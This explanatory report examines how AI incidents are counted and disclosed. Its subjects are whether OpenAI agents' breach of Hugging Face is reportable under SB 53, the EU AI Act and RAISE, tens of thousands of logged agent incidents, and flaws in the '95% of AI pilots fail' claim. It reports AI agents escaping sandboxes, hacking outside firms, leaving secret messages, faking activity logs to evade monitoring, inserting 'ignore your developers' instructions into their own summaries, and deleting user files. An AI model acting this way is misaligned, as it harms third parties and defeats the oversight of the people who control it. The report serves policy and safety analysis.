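3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
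4. A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

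The text suggests why the officials reached their conclusion about the first three kinds, though this is an inference and not their stated reasoning. The breach doesn't fit the first kind because, although the agents stole credentials, data and code, there is no sign that they took a frontier model's weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but the third kind also requires an injury. The San Francisco Public Press summed up the law's approach to hacking as "no harm, no need to report".

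The breach falls short of the second kind only on the amount of harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, two of the three listed forms of conduct, but the known damage is far below $1 billion. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage, so even a market panic wouldn't have made the breach reportable.

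The fourth kind is much harder to rule out, because it requires no injury. According to Mission Local, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than news reports suggest, and it may not cover OpenAI's test. It applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only if the evaluation was designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local similarly describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. But OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, and OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" in its technical report. The company could still argue that prompting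 models to find complex attack paths also invites them to evade monitoring.

That leaves "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the statute doesn't explain how to measure. Agents that can escape a test and break into a well-defended company arguably show that a billion-dollar attack is more likely than people thought. But these agents broke in to get the answers to a test, and they got them while doing far less than a billion dollars in damage. Officials could reasonably have decided either way, and the case for counting the breach is stronger than Snow's brief answer implies.

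The breach could be reportable even though the research model was unreleased. SB 53 requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so lawmakers clearly expected some reports about models the public had never used.

### Europe's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms. Reporting deadlines vary by harm. The last column below is an inference about how the definition applies to the breach, not a regulator's finding.

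| Harm | Deadline | Did the breach cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days | No known case |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Almost certainly not |
| Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | Possibly, if the agents took personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Arguable |

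Whether the breach qualifies under the EU definition depends mostly on what "serious harm to property" means. Four stolen code repositories and 41 compromised servers are a real loss to Hugging Face, but a regulator might consider the harm modest if the company recovered quickly. The EU definition has no dollar threshold like California's $1 billion, so a breach of this size can qualify more easily, though the outcome is less predictable.

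These deadlines come from Article 73, which covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the high-risk rules aren't yet in force, and that the related duties on many organisations using such systems start only in December 2027. Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a code of practice that OpenAI signed sets similar deadlines of two to 15 days.

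OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. The notification isn't evidence that the breach met the definition, since a company may notify a regulator as a precaution or because it expects questions anyway. If the EU published the number of notifications it received, the breach would add one to that number, but it might add nothing to a count of confirmed serious incidents.

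### The same definition in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the act that tied reportable incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

California's definition includes incidents with a single injury, or none in the case of deception. This change matters more than lowering the threshold from 100 people to "more than 50", because few accidents would fall between the two figures. If a model escaped its developer's control and injured one person, the incident would now be reportable in both states.

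The deadlines still differ. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report. SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Except in those emergencies, New York should therefore hear about an incident sooner than California, but not about more kinds of incident. Adding the two states' totals would count many incidents twice, because the same few companies would report the same events to both.

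### What an official count would leave out

Three cases in the AI Incident Database show how different an official count would be from the database's own. The table treats each case as if it had happened under the law in question.

| Event | California and New York | EU definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to California officials | Uncertain |
| Adam Raine's suicide after using ChatGPT | Probably not, unless a chatbot's bad answers are a "loss of control" | Possibly, if the chatbot contributed to his death |
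| $25.6 million deepfake fraud at Arup | No | Possibly, as serious harm to property |
| Dutch childcare benefits scandal | No, because no frontier model was involved | Probably, as a breach of fundamental rights |

The database counts the last three as incidents, and the breach would easily meet its definition too. California's count could include none of the four.

Even an incident that meets the EU's broader definition might not be reported. The duty to report covers only certain systems and models, probably not including the software used to deceive Arup's employee. An official EU count will therefore cover only serious harms from regulated AI that a provider has recognised and reported, which is much narrower than a count of all serious harms from AI.

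California will publish its first figures in 2027. The law requires Cal OES to produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Members of the public can also submit reports, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the published total could depend on how much time its staff have.

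Johnson (2025) points out on the news site CalMatters that anonymity will prevent the public from learning which models were involved. The individual reports are also exempt from California's public records law. People outside government will be unable to check California's total entry by entry, as they can with the OECD monitor's labels, or recalculate it with a different threshold.

A total of zero would be particularly hard to interpret, because it could mean that frontier models caused no grave harm, that they caused plenty of harm below the threshold, or that companies didn't report what they should have. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

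### How low should the threshold be?

The main argument for a high threshold is that mandatory reporting can create a lot of paperwork without adding much knowledge. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that disclosure rules "can backfire" and fail to produce useful information. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving very specific capabilities, and thinks broader reports could expose companies to lawsuits.

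Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitoring already produces so many alerts that companies struggle to check them all. If companies had to report every alert to the state, Cal OES would face the same problem with less technical knowledge and no direct access to the systems. It could easily miss the important cases among the tens of thousands in AI companies' own logs.

Confidentiality is another reason for caution. A detailed report of a break-in may reveal unfixed weaknesses, and a company that expects its report to become public has a reason to write as little as possible. SB 53 requires officials to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before they share a report with other parts of government.

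But California could protect confidentiality without collecting fewer reports. It could require reports of smaller incidents, keep the details secret under its existing rules and publish the totals. GovAI suggests that governments pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Someone from the Future Society, a nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed system can also reduce litigation risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably.

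GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also uses a working definition of "incident" that includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. Its reasons for collecting reports include finding new risks, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance, all of which are easier with reports of many small incidents than with reports of a few disasters. Sidhu and colleagues add that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing so.

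This argument is especially strong for SB 53, because the law is partly meant to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes a dilemma: governments that act early may choose bad policies, but those that wait may act too late. A reporting threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries does little to resolve this dilemma, because the evidence arrives only after a disaster. The clause on deception could provide earlier warnings, but not if officials interpret it too narrowly to cover the Hugging Face breach.

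However, "near miss" may not be the best term for what the law leaves out. Hugging Face lost code and data, so the breach was a near miss only in relation to some greater harm, and nobody can say how close it came to causing $1 billion in damage. If the law covered near misses but kept the $1 billion figure, companies would argue about how close each incident came. Lowering the harm threshold, so that breaking into another company's systems is enough, would be clearer and would probably add only a modest number of reports. The volume of reports is therefore a weak reason to exempt break-ins, though it is a good reason to exempt some of the odd actions seen in tests.

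Without such a rule, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the breach, but limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI says its agents had begun communicating in unexpected ways in May, before that period. The two organisations also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

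### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

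The wording of OpenAI's amendment closely fits the Hugging Face breach and would make it reportable. It requires no deaths and no minimum loss, and the word "could" seems to include attempts that fail. But other serious incidents might still go unreported. The definition wouldn't cover the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems during the same episode, because OpenAI isn't a third party, even though the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios. Deleting another company's files without reading them might not qualify either, since the definition concerns confidential information.

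The governor's office defended SB 53, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, so changing the definition of a critical safety incident would take either a new law or a broader interpretation by officials. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's unfinished tasks.

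State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would also have required outside audits, which might have uncovered the agents' behaviour without anyone having to decide whether it was reportable.

Congress may set a national rule that could replace the state ones. One version of a bill called the FRONTIER Act would override state requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and RAISE. SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead of state ones, if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter. The federal rules wouldn't have to require reports to California, so the state's count could fall even if the number of incidents didn't.

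### Incidents that investors hear about

US securities law also generally requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to disclose "material" information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. An incident can seriously harm someone without being material to a company worth trillions of dollars.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how many known incidents get through this filter. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the 12 months after the incident.

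The filings described only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, in enough detail to identify them. For three more, the filings mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation. For 278, the company discussed the same general type of technology or harm but not the event itself, and for the other 22 the researchers found nothing related.

The share of incidents that companies "disclosed" therefore ranges from 1% to 93%, depending on what counts as disclosure:

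| What counts as disclosure | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| The filing identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| It identifies the incident or a legal consequence | 7 | 2.3% |
| It does either, or discusses both the technology and the type of harm | 91 | 29.6% |
| It contains any related language | 285 | 92.8% |

The first two rows are the most useful for learning what happened. Investors can learn very little about past incidents from a general warning that AI may produce biased or harmful results. The researchers also didn't check whether companies added such warnings after an incident, so the warnings may have been there for years.

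The low figures aren't evidence that companies broke the law, and Chincholikar and Chawla don't claim they did. Many of the incidents were minor, and the study classed only 42 as severe. Under the broader definition of disclosure in the table's second row, companies disclosed two of those 42 (4.8%) and four of the 215 least serious incidents (1.9%). With only seven such disclosures in total, the difference could easily be due to chance.

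Money and legal trouble seem to affect disclosure more than the severity of the harm does. Two of the disclosures involved large reported losses, about $304 million at Zillow and about $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. Company size probably matters too. The study's figures imply that the five companies with the most incidents (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon) disclosed three of their 254 incidents, while the other 16 companies disclosed four of 53. These numbers are small, but one would expect this pattern if a loss that matters to Zillow would hardly be noticeable at Alphabet.

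The study's denominator of 307 incidents excludes 243 at private companies, presumably including OpenAI's, and 400 for which the researchers couldn't confidently identify a company. Of the 307, 55 were too recent for a full year of filings, but leaving them out raises the share with any specific disclosure only from 2.3% to 2.8%. The search also covered only three types of SEC filing, so a company that discussed an incident only on an earnings call or its own website would count as not having disclosed it.

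In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to specify which AI incidents are material, and they draw on its 2023 rule about reporting cybersecurity incidents. Their examples include major service outages, errors that require fixes for many customers, and the loss of access to another company's essential model. This would produce another kind of count, because an investor may care more about a day-long outage, which the AI Incident Database would usually exclude, than about a wrongful arrest.

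## Tens of thousands of incidents in AI companies' own logs

On September 26, 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in AI companies' own logs, when the public had heard of dozens. A total that large is unsurprising for companies that run so many tests, and it is poor evidence of how often AI harms anyone. The more worrying cases are the far fewer in which models affected outsiders, sometimes months before the companies noticed.

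### What the total includes

According to Mills's unnamed sources, these are incidents in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". This threshold is very low because it requires no harm, and the word "would" means that an incident can count even if no outside evaluator has seen it. The headline calls them "security incidents", but the examples include self-prompting, in which a model gives itself instructions, and that doesn't necessarily breach security. OpenAI's wording, quoted in the title of CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, is about as loose.

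The total includes incidents from both internal tests and real use, and both failed and successful attempts to get around guardrails. In some of the tests, people were deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents in the total caused no known real-world harm.

Most of these logged events would probably fall outside the public databases' definitions of an incident. For example, a model might try to leave its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, and fail. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, this usually isn't even a near harm, because a routine safeguard worked. Under the OECD's definitions, it is at most a hazard.

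It is also unclear what counts as one incident. If every action counted, three episodes would be enough to reach tens of thousands. OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents hit a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times. The Hugging Face breach involved 17,000 or more automated actions, which brings the total for the three episodes to about 50,000.

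### Counting by test run

Mills explains the size of the total by the number of test runs. A run is one attempt at a task, and it counts once whether the model breaks one rule or a thousand. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more, so there can be tens of thousands of incidents even if models break rules in only a small percentage of runs.

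| Test runs | Incidents at 0.1% | Incidents at 1.5% | Incidents at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 25,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 15,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 150,000 | 2.5 million |

The companies' logs may be much larger than "hundreds of thousands" suggests. In an assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic described searching roughly 481 million transcripts, or records of what a model did during training and testing. Some transcripts come from the same test run, since helper agents have their own logs. If 50,000 incidents turned up in 481 million transcripts, the rate would be only about one in 10,000.

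### Provoked and unprovoked behaviour

Mills took the 1.5% in the table from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The figure is the share of certain test runs in which the model tried to escape its sandbox. Anthropic emphasised that these were adversarial experiments, with tasks that the model couldn't solve without escaping. The result is worth knowing, but it isn't a rate for ordinary use.

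Behaviour is provoked when testers design a situation to bring it out, and unprovoked when it occurs during other work. Siren, a newer Anthropic test, is openly designed to provoke behaviour. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

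Whether that counts as a lot of incidents depends on the threshold. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. They went on to use what was there without reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%. If a company ran one model through 1,700 such scenarios once, it would log between 357 and 544 incidents under the looser definition and between 10 and 27 under the stricter one. Twenty or thirty repetitions would produce about 10,000 of the looser kind. Anthropic published Siren two months after Mills's article, so its results only illustrate how quickly such tests can add to a total.

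Rates of provoked incidents also depend heavily on the instructions. When Anthropic described the sandbox in the prompt, stated the limits and told the model to stop and report problems, models reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. A few extra lines in the prompt could therefore cut 1,000 incidents to between 40 and 320. Anthropic cautioned against treating any of these percentages as the risk in real use.

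Hacking tests are harder to classify. The testers ask the model to attack a simulated target, which invites aggressive behaviour, but they don't ask it to touch real systems. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so there is no reason to expect the same rate in ordinary coding sessions. The 19 actions in Incident 1633 also include activity by an OpenAI model, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported.

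A list restricted to unprovoked behaviour is much shorter. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour and includes 24 incidents from public documents. METR believes most of the incidents occurred in real use. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the 24, and an OpenAI blog post accounts for the other three. This split probably reflects how much each company had published more than how its models behave.

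### Which numbers are public

The table sorts the kinds of cases in the total by setting and outcome. The companies haven't published how many of the tens of thousands of incidents fall into each cell.

| Setting | No known effect on outsiders | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Tests built to tempt the model | 1.5% of runs (Opus 5.5, impossible tasks); 21–32% of scenarios (Siren) | No number |
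| Hacking tests | No total | 7 runs in Anthropic's own tests; 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs at the UK institute; the Hugging Face breach |
| Training and other internal tests | Individual cases, no total | 53 ChatGPT users' images posted online, no rate |
| Real use | No rate | Reports of deleted files and databases, no rate |

The percentages in the top row don't separate failed attempts from successful ones. The images in the third row come from a disclosure, described by Parekh, that OpenAI's agents had sent data from the company's training and testing systems to outside websites.

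Real use matters most to the public but has the least data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, covers the kind of harm that people worry about when they give an agent access to their computers. But calculating a rate would require a full count of such cases and the number of tasks that users gave the model.

### From 9.2 million transcripts to four incidents

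In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, which occurred in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed in Anthropic's own logs. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted them as one incident.

That search had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, in seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

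A web address in a log is not evidence of misbehaviour, but a careless headline could report 9.2 million suspicious incidents. The rate of serious runs is just as easy to distort. It fell from about one in 23,500 in July to one in 69 million after the wider search, mostly because Anthropic had added transcripts of models doing other things.

Four isn't a count of everything problematic in the logs either. The search could have missed any number of milder cases, and it relied on an AI reviewer. Anthropic found that one set of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

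Anthropic also reclassified the incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, contrary to their prompts. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and called this misalignment. The change would have raised a count of "misalignment incidents" at Anthropic without any new incidents.

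### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI's disclosures also group several events into one incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one incident that covers 27 summaries a model wrote of its own work, into which it had inserted instructions to ignore its developers. Another covers file uploads on two occasions, in October and January.

OpenAI announced a new disclosure procedure at the same time. Any employee can flag a case for review. The company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases will take longer. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. This policy is welcome, but it will probably raise the number of disclosed incidents even if the models behave no worse. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed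 another incident* quotes a company statement that neither OpenAI nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

More disclosures followed Mills's article. In early October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (Reuters, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026). It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months afterwards, and a six-day deadline can't help while an incident remains undiscovered.

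Neither company seems to have published a total that would confirm or correct the tens of thousands.

### A control problem or a lot of testing?

Mills took the number as a sign that the companies' problem is far more complex than the public knows. The alternative explanation is that companies running millions of difficult tests will record thousands of bad results.

The amount of testing probably explains most of the total. Companies are also making their tests more provocative. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had broadened its alignment testing to include impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. More tests, or more provocative ones, can raise the count even while the models improve, just as heavier use did with chatbots' poor answers about self-harm. Companies could lower the count most easily by testing less, but that would make everyone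 less safe.

Weak test environments also contributed to the cases that affected outsiders. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), experts blamed preventable weaknesses in how people had built the environments. The models were also running with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to carry out a cyberattack.

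But the case for a serious control problem would be just as strong if the logs held 2,000 problematic runs instead of tens of thousands. Anthropic's pre-release checks didn't reveal that its models could behave this badly, and the two affected organisations it first managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki posts only after outside researchers had published them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

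To tell whether control is improving, a company would need to repeat the same tests under the same instructions on each new model. Anthropic now runs Siren before releasing new Claude models. The rate of unjustified use was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and at most 1.6% for the newest models. This is a large improvement on tests built to tempt the models, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

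## The claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail

The report behind the claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail doesn't support it. A pilot is a limited trial of a tool before full use, and most of the organisations in the 95% had never piloted the kind of tool in question. Among those that had piloted an AI tool made for a specific task, 75% didn't succeed by the report's definition, compared with 20% for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. All of these percentages may rest on only 52 interviews.

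### From a report to a headline

Aditya Challapally, Chris Pease, Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari produced the July 2025 report *The GenAI Divide* with Project NANDA. The project started at MIT and builds infrastructure that lets AI agents find and work with one another.

The researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives and announcements, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences. They wrote in the first sentence of their summary that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from generative AI.

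Estrada (2025) made the figure famous on August 18 in *MIT report*, a newsletter from the business magazine Fortune. The headline said that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing, so the 95% referred to pilots instead of organisations. Estrada also described a much larger study, with 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Three days later, Kahn (2025) gave the same numbers in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, but it is unclear where they came from.

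Other outlets changed the base again. Semafor's *AI fails to bring businesses returns, report says* (2025) reported that 95% of "more than 300 organizations" had seen no financial return, which probably confuses the public initiatives with the organisations interviewed. Challapally may have contributed to the confusion, because Axios' *MIT study on AI profits rattles tech investors* (2025) cites Challapally as describing the study as a look at 300 public initiatives. Public announcements are a poor source for a failure rate in any case, because companies announce launches far more readily than disappointing results and seldom say what a tool earned.

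### 95% of what?

The 95% seems to come from a chart showing that, of all the organisations covered, 60% had investigated task-specific AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. For general-purpose chatbots, the figures were 80%, 50% and 40%.

The failure rate is the fraction of the chosen base that did not succeed. If the base is the 20% that ran task-specific pilots, and 5% succeeded, the failure rate is 1 − 5/20, or 75%.

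| Failure as a share of | Task-specific tools | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 95% | 60% |
| Those that investigated | 92% | 50% |
| Those that piloted | 75% | 20% |

Of every 100 organisations, 95 had no successful task-specific tool. Forty of those had never looked into one, 40 had looked but not run a pilot, and only 15 had run a pilot that didn't succeed. *How 95% escaped into the world* (2026), an essay from the newsletter Exponential View, compares counting the 80 that never ran a pilot as failures to saying people missed a flight they never booked.

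The 95% figure can still help show how widely companies had adopted these tools by early 2025, but a manager deciding whether to start a pilot would learn more from the 75% figure.

Challapally and colleagues confused the two before journalists did. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote that just 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value, which makes pilots the base of the percentage. They also described the result as a 95% failure rate for "enterprise AI solutions".

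However, 75% isn't necessarily the failure rate for pilots either, because the chart counts organisations and one organisation can run many pilots. Suppose 20 organisations run five pilots each, and five of the organisations have one success each. Then 75% of the organisations have no successful pilot, but 95 of the 100 pilots have failed. The headline could therefore be right by accident. The interview questions included how many pilots each organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many were now deployed at scale. Those answers would give a failure rate per pilot, but the chart doesn't use them.

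In the report, about 67% of projects with outside partners succeeded, compared with about 33% of internal builds. Any mix of the two must have a success rate between 33% and 67%, well above both 5% and 25%. These figures must therefore come from a different sample or rely on a looser definition of success, such as reaching production.

Estrada mistakenly reported that internal builds succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased tools, and Kahn repeated the error. That would put the success rate of internal builds at about 22% instead of 33%.

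### What counted as a success?

Challapally and colleagues used at least four standards for success. "Zero return" implies that any financial gain is enough, while "extracting millions in value" requires a large one. In the methods appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. The chart's definition requires users or executives to have remarked on a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact".

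Four invented projects show how much the choice matters:

| Project | Any financial return | Millions in value | In production, with measured results | Marked, lasting effect that people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts agency bills by $300,000 a year, more than it costs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saves staff an hour a day, but profit doesn't change | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks even in full use, with little visible effect | No | No | Yes | No |
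| Promising trial that is still running | No | No | No | No |
| **Failure rate** | **75%** | **100%** | **25%** | **50%** |

Because the chart's definition uses "and/or", a tool that made staff much more productive could count as a success without any effect on profit, so the 5% doesn't measure financial return. A tool can also make some money and still fail the chart's test if nobody considered the effect "marked". Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, pointed out in a LinkedIn post, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, that an unsuccessful project under this definition is not the same as one with zero return.

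The report also often refers to having no "measurable" effect on profit, a description that would also fit a company that never tried to measure the effect. In large companies, only a few people may know whether a tool has changed profits, and they aren't necessarily the ones who answer surveys at conferences.

The claim of zero return is even harder to reconcile with the results for chatbots, which 40% of organisations had successfully implemented. Challapally and colleagues addressed this by arguing that chatbots mainly improve individual productivity, not profit and loss. These gains don't always increase profit, since staff may spend the saved time on work that earns nothing. But improved productivity alone was enough for a task-specific tool to count as successful, so they should have explained why productivity gains from chatbots didn't count as a return.

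Many accounts of the report say that a project had to succeed within six months. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the standard as a marked and sustained impact in that time. According to the methods appendix, the researchers measured return on investment six months after the pilot. The appendix doesn't apply this six-month window to the chart's definition of success, so Wiblin seems to have combined two separate standards.

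If the six-month window did apply, it would exclude many recent projects. The fieldwork ran from January to June 2025, so researchers could measure a six-month return only for pilots that ended by December 2024. "The GenAI Divide" acknowledges that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate their success. A company that would have seen its first return in month nine would count among the 95% with zero return, although its return was only delayed.

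### How many companies is 5%?

The 5% could represent as few as two or three companies. The report doesn't state how many organisations the chart covers, but a note with it describes the figures as "directionally accurate based on individual interviews". This suggests that the figures come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin also assumes.

No whole number of organisations out of 52 gives 5%, as two would be 4% and three would be 6%. The 5% may be rounded, since all six percentages in the chart are multiples of five, or it may be calculated from a different base.

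The table shows what a success rate of about 5% would mean for each possible base. The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a percentage from a random sample.

| Possible base | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 organisations interviewed | 3 | 5.8% | 2% to 16% |
| 153 survey responses | 8 | 5.2% | 3% to 10% |
| 300 public initiatives | 15 | 5.0% | 3% to 8% |

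With a sample of 52 organisations, the actual failure rate could be anywhere from 84% to 98%. Even 84% is a large majority, so the small sample weakens the 95% claim less than the choice of denominator does.

The small sample matters much more for the 75% figure. If 52 organisations took part, only about ten had piloted a task-specific tool. Three successes out of ten gives an interval of 11% to 60% for the success rate, so the failure rate among organisations that ran pilots could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. *How 95% escaped into the world* gives a narrower range for success, 10% to 40%, but that range came from asking several AI models.

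These wide intervals are still too narrow, because they were calculated as if the sample were random. The researchers interviewed organisations that were willing to talk and surveyed people who attended conferences. Challapally and colleagues acknowledged that such organisations might be unusually experimental or cautious. A larger sample chosen in the same way wouldn't fix this problem. Challapally also told Estrada that companies were often reluctant to share their failure rates, which could have made the results look better than they were.

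According to the appendix, the researchers calculated confidence intervals "where applicable", but they gave none for the 95%.

### The case against the report

Werbach's main complaint is that the report doesn't show where the 95% comes from. The interviewers asked whether organisations had observed a measurable return from any generative AI deployment, but the report doesn't give the answers. If 95% had said no, Werbach would expect the report to include that result. Werbach also objects to calling the figures "directionally accurate", because "95% of organisations get zero return" is a specific factual claim rather than a direction. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), by the technology analyst firm Futuriom, also found no data behind the figure.

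The 95% figure most likely comes from the chart, since 100% minus 5% is 95%. If so, the criticism is more serious, because the opening claim about zero return from generative AI would be based on a chart about something else.

Few people could check the report when it became famous. Werbach requested a copy through a form on Project NANDA's website, received nothing, and eventually found one attached to someone else's LinkedIn post. Wiblin says the report wasn't publicly available anywhere when Estrada's article spread, but *How 95% escaped into the world* uses the Internet Archive to show that it was on MIT's website from August 18 to September 16. Either way, most people who repeated the number had probably not read the report.

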